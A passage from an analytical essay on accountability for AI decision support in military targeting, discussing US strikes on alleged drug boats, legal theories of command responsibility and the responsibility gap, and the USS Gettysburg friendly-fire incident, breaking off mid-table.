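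Reasons fail when they fit a group of vessels but not the vessel in question. Take an invented case in which 2,000 small boats use a route in wartime and 100 of them carry weapons to the enemy. A model flags 90 of those 100, and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 boats. The share of flagged boats that carry weapons is then

90 / (90 + 95) ≈ 49%.

The model classifies roughly 95% of all the boats correctly, yet a boat it flags is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Although its overall accuracy is a reason to trust the system in general, it gives an officer hardly any reason to sink a flagged boat without looking further.

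A government can fail to account properly for an attack even when the attack itself was faultless. A submarine might sink an enemy supply ship on proper orders and good evidence, and the government might then seal the file permanently and tell the legislature only that a hostile vessel is gone. Nobody outside the government could then tell whether the attack was a mistake. Navies have reasons for secrecy, since evidence can reveal a sensor's location or an informant's identity. But a judge or a legislative committee can examine evidence in private, and a government can usually publish its legal reasoning without exposing sources.

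### Does human approval make an attack legitimate?

Defenders of AI decision-support systems often point out that a person approves every attack. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attack is legitimate only if someone has judged whether the law and the facts allow an attack on this particular target.
2. Only a person can make that judgement.
3. A decision-support system can't attack anything until a person approves.
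4. A person who approves an attack has made the judgement.
5. Therefore, attacks that people approve with the help of such a system are legitimate.

The conclusion is too strong even if every premise is true. Judgement about the target is one condition of legitimacy, and an attack that meets it may still lack a legal basis or proper authority. A more careful conclusion would be that human approval secures the reasons for the attack.

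Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, denies even that, because she rejects the fourth premise. She argues that Anthropic, in refusing to work on autonomous weapons, seems to treat the presence of a human as the main safeguard. In her terms, a person who can intervene in time has control but may still not exercise judgement, which means weighing the circumstances and deciding whether the target is lawful.

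With an autonomous weapon, people make their judgement in advance and in general terms, and the weapon then operates in circumstances they did not foresee. With decision support, the problem arises earlier, while the software is processing the data. The software selects the features it has found relevant, correlates them and produces a target profile. The operator receives this profile without the context that gave the data its meaning. Villar's example is a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities and loses protection only while doing so. Judging such a case requires knowing what the person is doing at the time, which a match with a profile does not establish.

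Villar then argues that the public accepts an attack as legitimate when it believes that the attackers took due care to spare civilians. Having a human in the loop encourages that belief, but if the operator doesn't know enough to verify the target, the attackers have not taken due care and the attack only appears legitimate. She makes an exception for software that only displays information and leaves people to work out what they may attack.

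Her objection shows that the fourth premise doesn't hold as a general rule, since someone can approve a target without having judged it. But she also claims that target profiles *prevent* operators from judging, and she offers no experiments or records of operators' behavior to support this. An officer with time and access to the original images can check a profile against them. The type of target matters too, since an operator needs far less context to judge an enemy frigate than a fishing boat suspected of scouting, which is much closer to Villar's civilian. Her suggestion that militaries turned to decision support to win public acceptance is weaker still, because navies wanted such software for its speed long before the debate about autonomous weapons began.

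The best reply to Villar is that approval remains necessary even though it is not enough. A court can summon the officer who approved an attack, ask what they knew, compare the answer with the records and punish them for lying. A language model can also produce a paragraph of reasons, but nobody can put it under oath or make it bear the consequences of a bad answer. An officer who expects such questions also has a motive to look for good reasons before firing. (It does not follow that someone must click a button for each target, since the person who switched a missile defence system to automatic can also be made to explain that choice.)

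"The system recommended it" would be a poor answer in court, because it describes what the software did and gives no reason to attack the target. The officer can justify the attack only if they had their own reasons for it, which depends on whether their approval was a real decision. Accountability also requires that someone with the power to demand an answer does so.

### The US strikes on alleged drug boats

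That assumption is in doubt in the American campaign against small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats that it says carry drugs. The strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd it has disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248, CBS News reports in *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*. News agencies' counts differ slightly. They rely on public statements because US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not release a full accounting (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Operation Southern Spear*, 2026).

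The government's legal case is that the United States is at war with the cartels. On 4 September 2025 President Trump notified Congress of the first strike, called them "terrorist organizations" and cited their "paramilitary capabilities". A Justice Department opinion concludes that the country is in a non-international armed conflict with the cartels, meaning a war between a state and an organised armed group. The opinion is secret, as the newsletter writer theiceman notes in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. If the opinion is right, US forces may legally attack the cartels' fighters without first trying to arrest them.

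Critics answer that there is no such war. International courts recognise a war between a state and a group only where the group is organised enough to fight and the two have engaged in sustained armed violence. Some cartels may be organised enough, but the government has not shown sustained fighting between them and US forces. Selling drugs is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, however many people the drugs kill. Putting a group on a terrorism list lets a government freeze the group's money but doesn't start a war. Without a war, the police rules for smugglers apply, and they allow killing only to stop an imminent threat to life. Even in a war, someone paid to drive a boat full of cocaine is hard to describe as a fighter.

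Critics of the strikes make three different charges. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, calls the strikes extrajudicial killings of civilians (Bert, *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, 2026). A UN expert has said they may be war crimes (Campbell, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, 2026), and a former State Department lawyer has called them crimes against humanity. War crimes can occur only in an armed conflict, so a critic who denies that there is one has to rely on the other two charges. On the public evidence, the critics are right about the main point. The government could weaken their case by publishing its legal opinion and evidence of the fighting that an armed conflict requires.

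It is clearer who directed the strikes than whether the president could legally order them. Until February 2026, Southern Command's releases named Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, as the person directing the strikes. After that, they named the command's own head, General Francis Donovan. US law, as summarised by the Department of War Office of Inspector General, lets a president act without Congress in an emergency created by an attack on the country, its territories or its forces. Congress has not authorised the strikes. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop them, but that vote did not authorise them.

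### Reasons for striking a particular boat

Donovan told Congress in March 2026 that the military chooses targets by what they are doing and by whether the people aboard belong to a designated terrorist organisation. Both criteria concern the individual boat, as a good reason should. The public cannot check whether the military applies them well, because the full list of designated organisations is secret and the military gives a stock explanation for its strikes. The announcement of the 30 November strike described a fast boat on established trafficking routes and said that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026) describes the route in nearly the same words. Every innocent boat in the area shares the route. The intelligence might be a good reason, but the November announcement discloses none of it.

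Some of the information made public suggests mistakes. Turse (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* that a senior Pentagon official conceded that one strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. The boat was carrying surprisingly many people for a drug run.

In September 2026 US forces also seized several vessels that they said refuelled smugglers' boats, handed the crews to Ecuador and then sank the vessels. An Ecuadorian judge freed 28 of the crew within a day of their arrival because prosecutors had not shown evidence of a crime (Bureaucracy Times, *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats*, 2026). The 28 may still have been guilty, as evidence may have sunk with the vessels or never reached the prosecutors. But because US forces captured them instead of killing them in a strike, they could have a hearing.

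Capture is often possible. Between April and June 2026, the Coast Guard carried out 25 drug interdictions, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 suspects. In the same period, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. The boats it struck may have been harder to stop. But if police rules apply, the government has to explain why boarding would not have worked for each one.

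The legal theory also affects how the Pentagon counts the dead. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but counted nobody from the boats among them, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Government officials who spoke to The Intercept called the casualty report "sickening" and a "joke" (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026). Southern Command maintains that everyone killed in the boat strikes was an affiliated member of a designated organisation. Under that assumption, the civilian death count from the boats will be zero however many strikes there are, so it is not evidence of careful targeting.

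### The shipwrecked survivors

The first attack, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people. Two of them survived the initial explosion and clung to the wreckage until Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second strike that killed them. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that he consulted the command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before giving the order.

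As Turse's title indicates, the justification depended on whether the two had surrendered. But the law also protects shipwrecked people who refrain from hostile acts, and people holding on to a wreck don't have to signal anything to qualify. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. To defend the second strike, the government would have to show that the two were still fighting, or that the strike had some other lawful target and that killing them was not excessive. The strike is even harder to defend if there was no war.

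This case is evidence that human approval does not guarantee careful judgement. Bradley, a senior officer, made the decision and had time to take legal advice. Villar worries that software deprives the person in the loop of context, but more context does not help if that person applies the wrong rule, and Bradley already knew the most important fact, that there were survivors.

### Who has been able to check

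Congress has asked for more information than it has publicly received. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of the strikes. Video can show whether survivors were waving or reaching for a weapon, but not why anyone thought the boat belonged to a cartel. Bert argues that Congress could use the annual defence bill to end the strikes.

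The courts have so far dealt mainly with documents. The watchdog group American Oversight has sued for records of an alleged order by Hegseth to "kill everybody". In October 2026 a federal judge ordered the administration to disclose, out of public view, who had reviewed the secret legal memorandum (Ramirez, *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification*, 2026). The order does not release the memorandum's contents to the public or rule on whether the strikes are lawful.

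The Pentagon's inspector general announced a more direct check in May 2026, an evaluation of whether the military "followed the established framework of the six-phase Joint Targeting Cycle", as the Washington Examiner reports in *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). The evaluation was still under way when the inspector general reported on the third quarter of the year, and no result has been published. A separate evaluation covers how Southern Command processes and shares intelligence.

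These evaluations could reveal a lot about the reasons for individual strikes, such as whether analysts had confirmed who was aboard. They are less likely to settle whether the campaign is lawful. If the guidance that opens the targeting cycle wrongly treats smugglers as enemy fighters, staff could complete every later phase correctly and still kill people the law protects.

### Whether AI was involved

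Nothing on the public record establishes that AI helped to choose the boats. Southern Command has had the Maven Smart System for years. Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's AI chief and once an adviser to the command, has said it previously used Maven to find a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded. When theiceman asked whether Maven or any other AI had a role in the strikes, a spokesperson declined to say, citing operational security. A source familiar with the operations said Special Operations Command was adamant that it had not used Maven. Southern Command's own staff may still have used it, or someone may have used a different AI system.

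On 19 March 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Donovan to commit to not using AI in decisions to use lethal force. He replied by describing the previous night's targeting process: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." AI decision support is also data that helps people make decisions, so his answer would be true whether the process relied heavily on Maven or used no AI at all. His answer also covers only one night and, as theiceman quotes it, contains no commitment.

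Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks there is a strong circumstantial case that the campaign uses Maven, because it involves finding small, fast boats across vast waters and has kept up a steady tempo. Her point about the search is reasonable, because Maven began as a tool for sorting drone footage. The tempo is weak evidence, since the 73 disclosed strikes up to 30 November average one every six days, a rate that human analysts could plausibly sustain.

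If Maven did find every boat, people still approved the strikes, but their approval could not create the armed conflict on which the government's legal case depends. If no AI was involved, people did all the work that Villar fears software will take over, and the legal basis is just as doubtful. The commitment Gillibrand wanted would have kept AI out of the decision, but it would not have made the strikes lawful.

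AI would change what an investigator needs to ask. If a model flagged boats for their speed and route, a court or committee would want to know how many innocent boats it also flagged, and whether an analyst found independent evidence before the strike. They can't ask this if the command won't confirm that it used such a system. Even if people chose every target without AI, investigators would need the intelligence on each boat to judge whether the choice was sound, and the military has not made that intelligence public for any of the 73.

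## Who is responsible for a decision that AI informed

An investigator who had all the evidence behind a strike would still have to decide who should answer for it. In a hypothetical naval war, a frigate's software labels a contact as an enemy missile boat, the captain orders an attack, and the missile sinks a ferry. "Who is responsible?" could be a question about causes, blame, professional duty, crime or a state's obligations, and each question may have a different answer.

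### Five kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility extends to everyone and everything that contributed to the sinking, including the captain, the sailor who launched the missile, the engineer who trained the software on too few pictures of ferries, the software itself and perhaps the fog. Moral responsibility, unlike causal responsibility, implies blame, so it depends on what people knew and what else they could have done.

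Professional responsibility comes with a post. Under US Navy regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", and the Navy can remove captains it no longer trusts without showing that they committed a crime. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), investigators found that the captain had left safe navigation to subordinates, contrary to regulations. The Navy removed him, although the investigators also thought that his last-minute rudder order had probably prevented worse damage.

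Criminal responsibility requires an offence and, for war crimes, usually a guilty state of mind. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and must make reparation for their violations of the law, whether or not any individual is guilty. In a report on autonomous weapons, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2022) accordingly treats criminal and state responsibility as separate frameworks. Parts of the law on states are still disputed. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines how the UN Charter's ban on force applies when an AI-enabled system carries out an engagement that nobody intended.

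After the ferry sinks, then, the state could owe compensation and the captain could lose the ship while no court could convict anyone.

The answer to each question can also be several people. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) argues that a military chain of command has no single moral decision maker, and that delegating a choice or declining to act is also a moral decision. Suppose that, weeks before the captain saw the contact, an admiral sent the frigate into a busy strait with software that nobody had tested there. The admiral had already made a moral decision about the risk to ferries.

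### Why command responsibility fits badly

In law, "command responsibility" makes superiors criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. The doctrine is much narrower than its name, which seems to cover the case of the captain and the ferry. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sets out its three elements: the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them.

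Software doesn't fit this description. Coco cites the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro's article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* and agrees that controlling a weapon is different in kind from controlling people. The doctrine also presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which requires a mind capable of intent. A captain also can't punish a classifier, although they can retrain it or switch it off.

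A commander who orders an attack answers for the order directly, so liability doesn't depend on a subordinate having committed a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists ordering a crime as a separate ground of liability. If the captain knew that the contact was a ferry full of civilians and ordered the attack anyway, the software's label would be no defence. A person who uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty, but lawyers differ on how to describe that person's role. Some would say the person acts "through another person", with the system as an innocent agent. Coco prefers to call the human a direct perpetrator, arguing that the system is an instrument, not a person.

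Command responsibility still covers crimes by the people who work with the software. If analysts ashore approve every boat on a ranked list knowing that some are civilian, and their commander knows this and does nothing, the doctrine applies in the ordinary way because the analysts are subordinates committing crimes. What a commander "should have known" about the software is less clear. Courts could require real technical understanding, or only the caution of a sensible officer who isn't an engineer.

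Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza to argue that courts should adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to AI decision support. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no fault. The adaptation is plausible for commanders who let their staff misuse a system. But if a court treated the software itself as the subordinate, it would still have no subordinate's crime on which to base the commander's liability.

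*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) keeps the requirement of fault but proposes a presumption that shifts the burden of proof to superiors. This addresses a real difficulty in proving fault, since the armed forces hold the logs, the software and most of the witnesses. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof, so states would probably have to amend the treaty to adopt this presumption. A navy could much more easily adopt the same idea for its own inquiries by expecting a captain to produce the records that support a decision.

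### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" opened by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons three years later, in an article called "Killer Robots". Their combined reasoning has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee what it will do.
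2. A machine that learns from data behaves in ways that neither its makers nor its users can control or foresee.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it can't deserve blame or undergo punishment.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He considers who might be responsible. Programmers may have warned the navy that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control each killing but can't fairly be given full blame.

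The first premise is too strict. Drunk drivers may have no control when they crash, but people still blame them because they had control when they started drinking. People can also be blamed without foreseeing the particular accident, if they foresaw that kind of accident and had a reasonable way to avoid it.

How much people can foresee depends on where they stand. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ferries as missile boats, and that its errors are independent of one another. The captain who meets one ferry faces a small risk. Across a fleet that meets 200 ferries, the chance of at least one such error is

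1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The officials who put the classifier on every ship can therefore be almost certain that it will eventually mislabel a ferry, even though no captain can tell which one. This doesn't mean they intend to sink a ferry, since a label is not an attack and they may have required other checks. But if they required none, they can hardly call an attack on a ferry unforeseeable.

The second premise is true of some systems and exaggerated for others. A model that keeps learning at sea could change in ways that nobody aboard has approved. But developers can also train a model, test it and freeze it before it goes to a ship. Its individual errors are still hard to explain, but testers can measure how often they occur and in what conditions. The premise is somewhat stronger when wartime conditions differ from test conditions, though someone usually knows that they have changed. For example,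 an enemy might disguise missile boats as trawlers, or the ship might move to a sea with unfamiliar traffic.

Nearly everyone accepts that a machine can't bear blame, but a few scholars would consider punishing AI systems for what they call "hard AI crimes", meaning harms that can't be traced to any person's wrongdoing. Coco replies that criminal law punishes beings who can form an intention, understand what they did and suffer the consequences, and that current systems can do none of this. Deleting a classifier that contributed to a sinking might prevent another, but it would be a safety measure rather than a punishment, like scrapping a faulty radar.

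Even granting all this, the conclusion doesn't follow, because responsibility can be divided. Coco discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of identifying one culprit when programmers, companies, officers and politicians all contributed. In such cases we should expect several people to be partly responsible, and perhaps none to deserve severe punishment. There is a responsibility gap only if their combined responsibility is much less than the harm seems to call for.

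A navy may sink a ferry by mistake even when everyone involved has tested, trained and checked with care. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, thinks that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should then be criminally liable. She proposes making the state pay. Sailors caused blameless accidents long before machine learning, so a lack of culprits isn't new. Sparrow's best reply is that a navy which hands more decisions to machines is choosing to have more deaths for which nobody is to blame. This reply is about how many such deaths a navy may accept, and it needs evidence about error rates, which his original argument did not.

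### Deciding on information that nobody aboard can check

When AI only supports the decision, much of the responsibility gap closes because the captain controls whether the ship fires. The remaining problem is that the captain may be unable to foresee the consequences of firing. If the display shows a single hostile symbol and the captain has ninety seconds, no second sensor and no way to check the basis for that label, the captain has very little control over the reasons for launching the missile, despite having full control over the launch.

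A user can extend their will through a system or offload the decision to it. A guided missile extends a captain's will because the captain has decided which ship to hit, and the guidance carries out that decision at a greater distance than a gun could. A search tool does the same if the captain asks it for every vessel that met an enemy frigate last month, since the captain chose the criterion. The captain offloads the decision by letting the software decide which vessels are hostile and then firing at whichever is at the top of its list.

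The same software can support a captain's judgement or replace it, depending on whether the captain has formed a view of the contact. "Offloading" describes what the person has given up and doesn't imply that the software has gained anything, because software has no will of its own. Officers also rely on other people's judgement, but unlike a classifier, a sonar operator can share the blame for a bad call.

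Whether the captain is to blame for firing then depends on the alternatives. If the contact posed no immediate danger and the frigate could have waited for a helicopter to look at it, firing on an unchecked label was the captain's fault. If a missile might arrive in a minute and the system had a good record in those waters, the captain may have made a tragic but blameless mistake. The people who designed the watch so that nobody could check the label can still be blamed, as can a captain who accepted that arrangement in harbour when there was time to object.

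Commanders can also limit the damage from a system whose individual outputs they can't verify by restricting where and when they use it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI teams, discusses the scholar Miller's argument that commanders must restrict autonomous weapons by place and time to comply with the law. The equivalent for decision support would be to rely on a classifier in open ocean, where its test results hold, and to forbid attacks based on its output alone in a ferry lane. Captains could follow this rule without verifying the neural network, which is rarely possible at sea, because they can tell a ferry lane from open ocean.

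The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. The frigate's captain risks being blamed in this way because the captain's name is on the order. But the last person in the chain is not always a scapegoat, since that person is often the only one who could still have stopped the attack.

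### Mistakes, recklessness and wilful ignorance

The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if, because of it, the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires.

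The outcome for the frigate's captain depends on the captain's state of mind, because Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless a particular crime has a different rule. Massingham and McKenzie, in their work on weapons reviews, explain that the prosecution must generally prove that the accused either intended the result or knew it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, is not enough.

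The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader approach. As Coco explains, it convicted people of attacking civilians on proof of recklessness, in line with the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which excludes ordinary negligence. Its cases concerned attacks on land, and a court would have to decide whether the same standard applies to an attack on a ferry. A navy's own disciplinary law can punish even simple neglect, as American military law does for dereliction of duty.

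| What the captain thought | ICC, general rule | Yugoslavia tribunal's approach | Naval discipline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew it was a ferry and wanted to sink it | Guilty | Guilty | Punishable |
| Saw a serious risk that the label was wrong and fired anyway | Usually not guilty | Can be guilty | Punishable |
| Never noticed that the contact was following the ferry timetable | Not guilty | Not guilty | Punishable if careless |
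| Made the checks that time allowed and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Usually no offence |

AI decision support makes the second and third rows harder to tell apart. A prosecutor must show that the captain saw the risk, and a captain who has never learned how a classifier fails can truthfully deny having seen it. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), the legal scholar Kwik argues that this gives users of autonomous weapons a perverse incentive to stay ignorant. He models how a user's state of mind changes after a weapon has harmed civilians and the user must choose whether to investigate.

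The frigate's captain has the same incentive not to investigate. After the first ferry incident, the captain could have the logs examined and learn that the classifier confuses ferries with missile boats in rain. Relying on it in the next rainstorm would then be reckless. A captain who files the incident as bad luck and orders no inquiry can claim to be just as surprised by a second one. The captain who conscientiously investigates is therefore in greater legal danger than the one who doesn't.

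Criminal law has a partial answer. Many national courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule would cover a captain who told the staff not to open the logs, but probably not one who was merely incurious. Commanders also have a duty to take precautions, which an incurious captain may breach without committing a crime. The most direct remedy is for navies to make failure to investigate an error a professional offence in its own right, so that ignorance is no longer the safer choice, however an international court would rule on the second sinking.

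Coco considers lowering the threshold for war crimes to negligence, or even to strict liability for especially hazardous uses of AI. Either change would prevent defendants from pleading ignorance. But war crimes are supposed to be among the gravest offences, and a conviction for carelessness would put an exhausted watch officer in the same category as someone who massacred prisoners. Strict liability makes far more sense for the state, which can pay compensation without being labelled a criminal.

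### Developers and integrators

People who never boarded the frigate settled much of what the captain couldn't check. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around a military AI system into three groups. Developers create it, integrators fit it into an existing organisation and its equipment, and users work with the result. One person can belong to more than one group. The article is about decisions to go to war, but the division is just as useful for a ship.

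A developer's basic moral duties are to test the system on data like the data it will process in use, to report how often and when it fails, and to warn buyers about uses it can't support. Criminal law enforces very little of this. A developer who secretly altered a model so that it would label hospitals as targets could be guilty as a direct perpetrator. Otherwise, the most likely charge is aiding and abetting, for which the tribunals have required a substantial contribution to a crime. The Rome Statute also requires that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while customary law may accept knowledge alone. Both require that someone committed a crime, so a developer can't be guilty of aiding a captain who made an honest mistake.

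Victims fare little better with civil claims. Coco notes that weapons manufacturers typically have no legal duty of care to the people their products may harm. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992. A navy, as the customer, is in a stronger position. It can use the contract to set error limits and require the manufacturer to share test data and report faults, and it can refuse delivery.

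Integrators get less attention, according to Müller and colleagues, because nobody notices them when they do their job well. They are supposed to tell developers how the system will be used, and to ensure that users understand what it displays and can question it. Suppose the frigate's classifier rated the contact 55% likely to be a missile boat, and an integrator had set the display to show anything above 50% as a red symbol. The developer reported the doubt correctly and the captain read the symbol correctly. The doubt disappeared at the connection between them, which was the integrator's responsibility. (What an officer needs to see instead is a question about explanation.)

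Müller and colleagues argue that the mathematics behind most encryption is sound and that weaknesses usually arise from how people use it. In their example from the Second World War, the Japanese navy reused code words, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. A year later, the navy transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's full flight itinerary, and American fighters shot down his plane. Better user training might have prevented both mistakes.

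An integrator who knows that tired people will misread a display has foreseen the error and can change the display. The integrator is therefore more responsible, by the ordinary test of control and foresight, for a predictable misreading than the tired officer who makes it, though blaming the officer is sometimes fair.

### The missing standard for commanders

Professional responsibility depends on people knowing what their profession expects of them. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that Australian commanders don't know what is expected of them when AI recommends a target. It imagines an officer who receives a recommendation from an ally's model at 2:47 a.m. The ally's staff spent sixteen hours building the case, and the officer has met none of them. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal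 adviser.

The imagined officer asks over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. According to the article, Australia's March 2026 defence AI policy contains general principles but no standard that would answer this question. The strike goes well, but the officer spends six months wondering whether the improvised procedure was right.

The article accepts that a legal standard exists. Commanders must distinguish civilians from military objectives, take precautions, weigh the expected harm and act as a reasonable commander would. But there is no agreed account of what a reasonable commander does with a machine's recommendation when there are ninety seconds to decide. One question the article suggests for legal advisers would supply part of that account by asking whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI". This would be a demanding minimum,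 because an officer who couldn't answer yes would have to forgo the attack.

The paper bases its account of the commander's accountability on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. These deal mainly with breaches by subordinates, so they don't fit an officer who personally authorises a strike. However, Article 87 also requires commanders to ensure that their subordinates know their legal obligations, which gives senior officers a duty to train the person at the screen before a decision arises.

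Without an agreed standard, an inquiry has to decide afterwards how much checking was enough, and the officer learns what the duty was only when found to have breached it. As the article stresses at the end, an officer can still refuse to authorise the strike. That is good advice when the strike can wait, but holding fire can be fatal when the contact may be a missile heading for the ship.

### USS Gettysburg

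On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg faced that choice and shot down a US Navy fighter. The cruiser ran air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft there more than 200 times since October 2023, and the strike group had just carried out its first strikes on Houthi targets.

The Gettysburg joined the strike group in the Red Sea only on 18 December, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The cruiser had spent seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group. The Aviationist reports that the Navy cut joint training at sea before the deployment from a planned ten days to two because it was short of a refuelling ship. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team didn't understand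 when aircraft would leave or how they would return.

The strike aircraft took off around 5 p.m. on the 21st. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the cruiser Gettysburg was without Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, the Gettysburg's commanding officer, who called his superiors to voice concern.

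As the jets returned, the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre was changing over. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main air search radar. The group's radar aircraft also had radar trouble. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment malfunctioned, and the watch team didn't know it. Observers aboard thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

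At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already the 22nd in the Red Sea, the cruiser began firing. Its first missile destroyed a Super Hornet just after the two crew members ejected. Within about a minute it launched a second missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Aboard the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the watch had identified as a missile. For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the watch there gave no order to hold fire. Rescuers recovered both aviators.

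TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Link 16 had already worked poorly for weeks and that investigators listed several kinds of intermittent IFF failure, including stale data on the display. The Aviationist also states that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it describes unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system.

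The known faults in the incident concern conventional software, radios and identification equipment, and nothing published shows that the ship's automation involved machine learning. The case still closely resembles AI decision support, because people decided to fire based on a machine-generated picture of the sky and didn't notice the error in it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

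### What investigators found, and who could have prevented it

Press accounts differ by one word on the main finding against the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation as calling the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, The Washington Times (2025), Breaking Defense and The Aviationist print the same phrase. Only TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent", which is most likely a copying error. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), contains neither phrase and blames no individual.

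A mistake excuses a commander only if it is reasonable. Some of the facts favor the captain. An unknown contact was approaching during a real attack, his team believed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air, and the IFF equipment did not identify the contact as friendly. If all three beliefs had been sound, firing would have been easy to defend.

Investigators judged that Hodges made the wrong decision given the "totality of information available" to him. He knew that commanders had reassigned the jets that evening, and the data link had been down for three hours. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence even when the equipment works. Investigators also concluded that he had been able to understand and reduce the ship's equipment and training problems. A captain who doesn't know that a sensor has failed tonight can still know that it keeps failing, so he can be professionally responsible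 for his ignorance. This argument is weaker if Hodges's crew never told him about the failures, and investigators found that information about them had not properly reached the chain of command.

Blame for an unreasonable decision need not stop with the captain. The same finding continues that the engagement "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels", and investigators described his choices as constrained by earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control. What each group could have done, and what followed in public, looks like this:

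| Who | What they could have done | What the public knows of the consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The captain | Hold fire and question the IFF picture | Decision found unreasonable; left command in January 2025 |
| The cruiser's watch team | Report the faults, follow procedure and challenge the identification | Criticised as a group |
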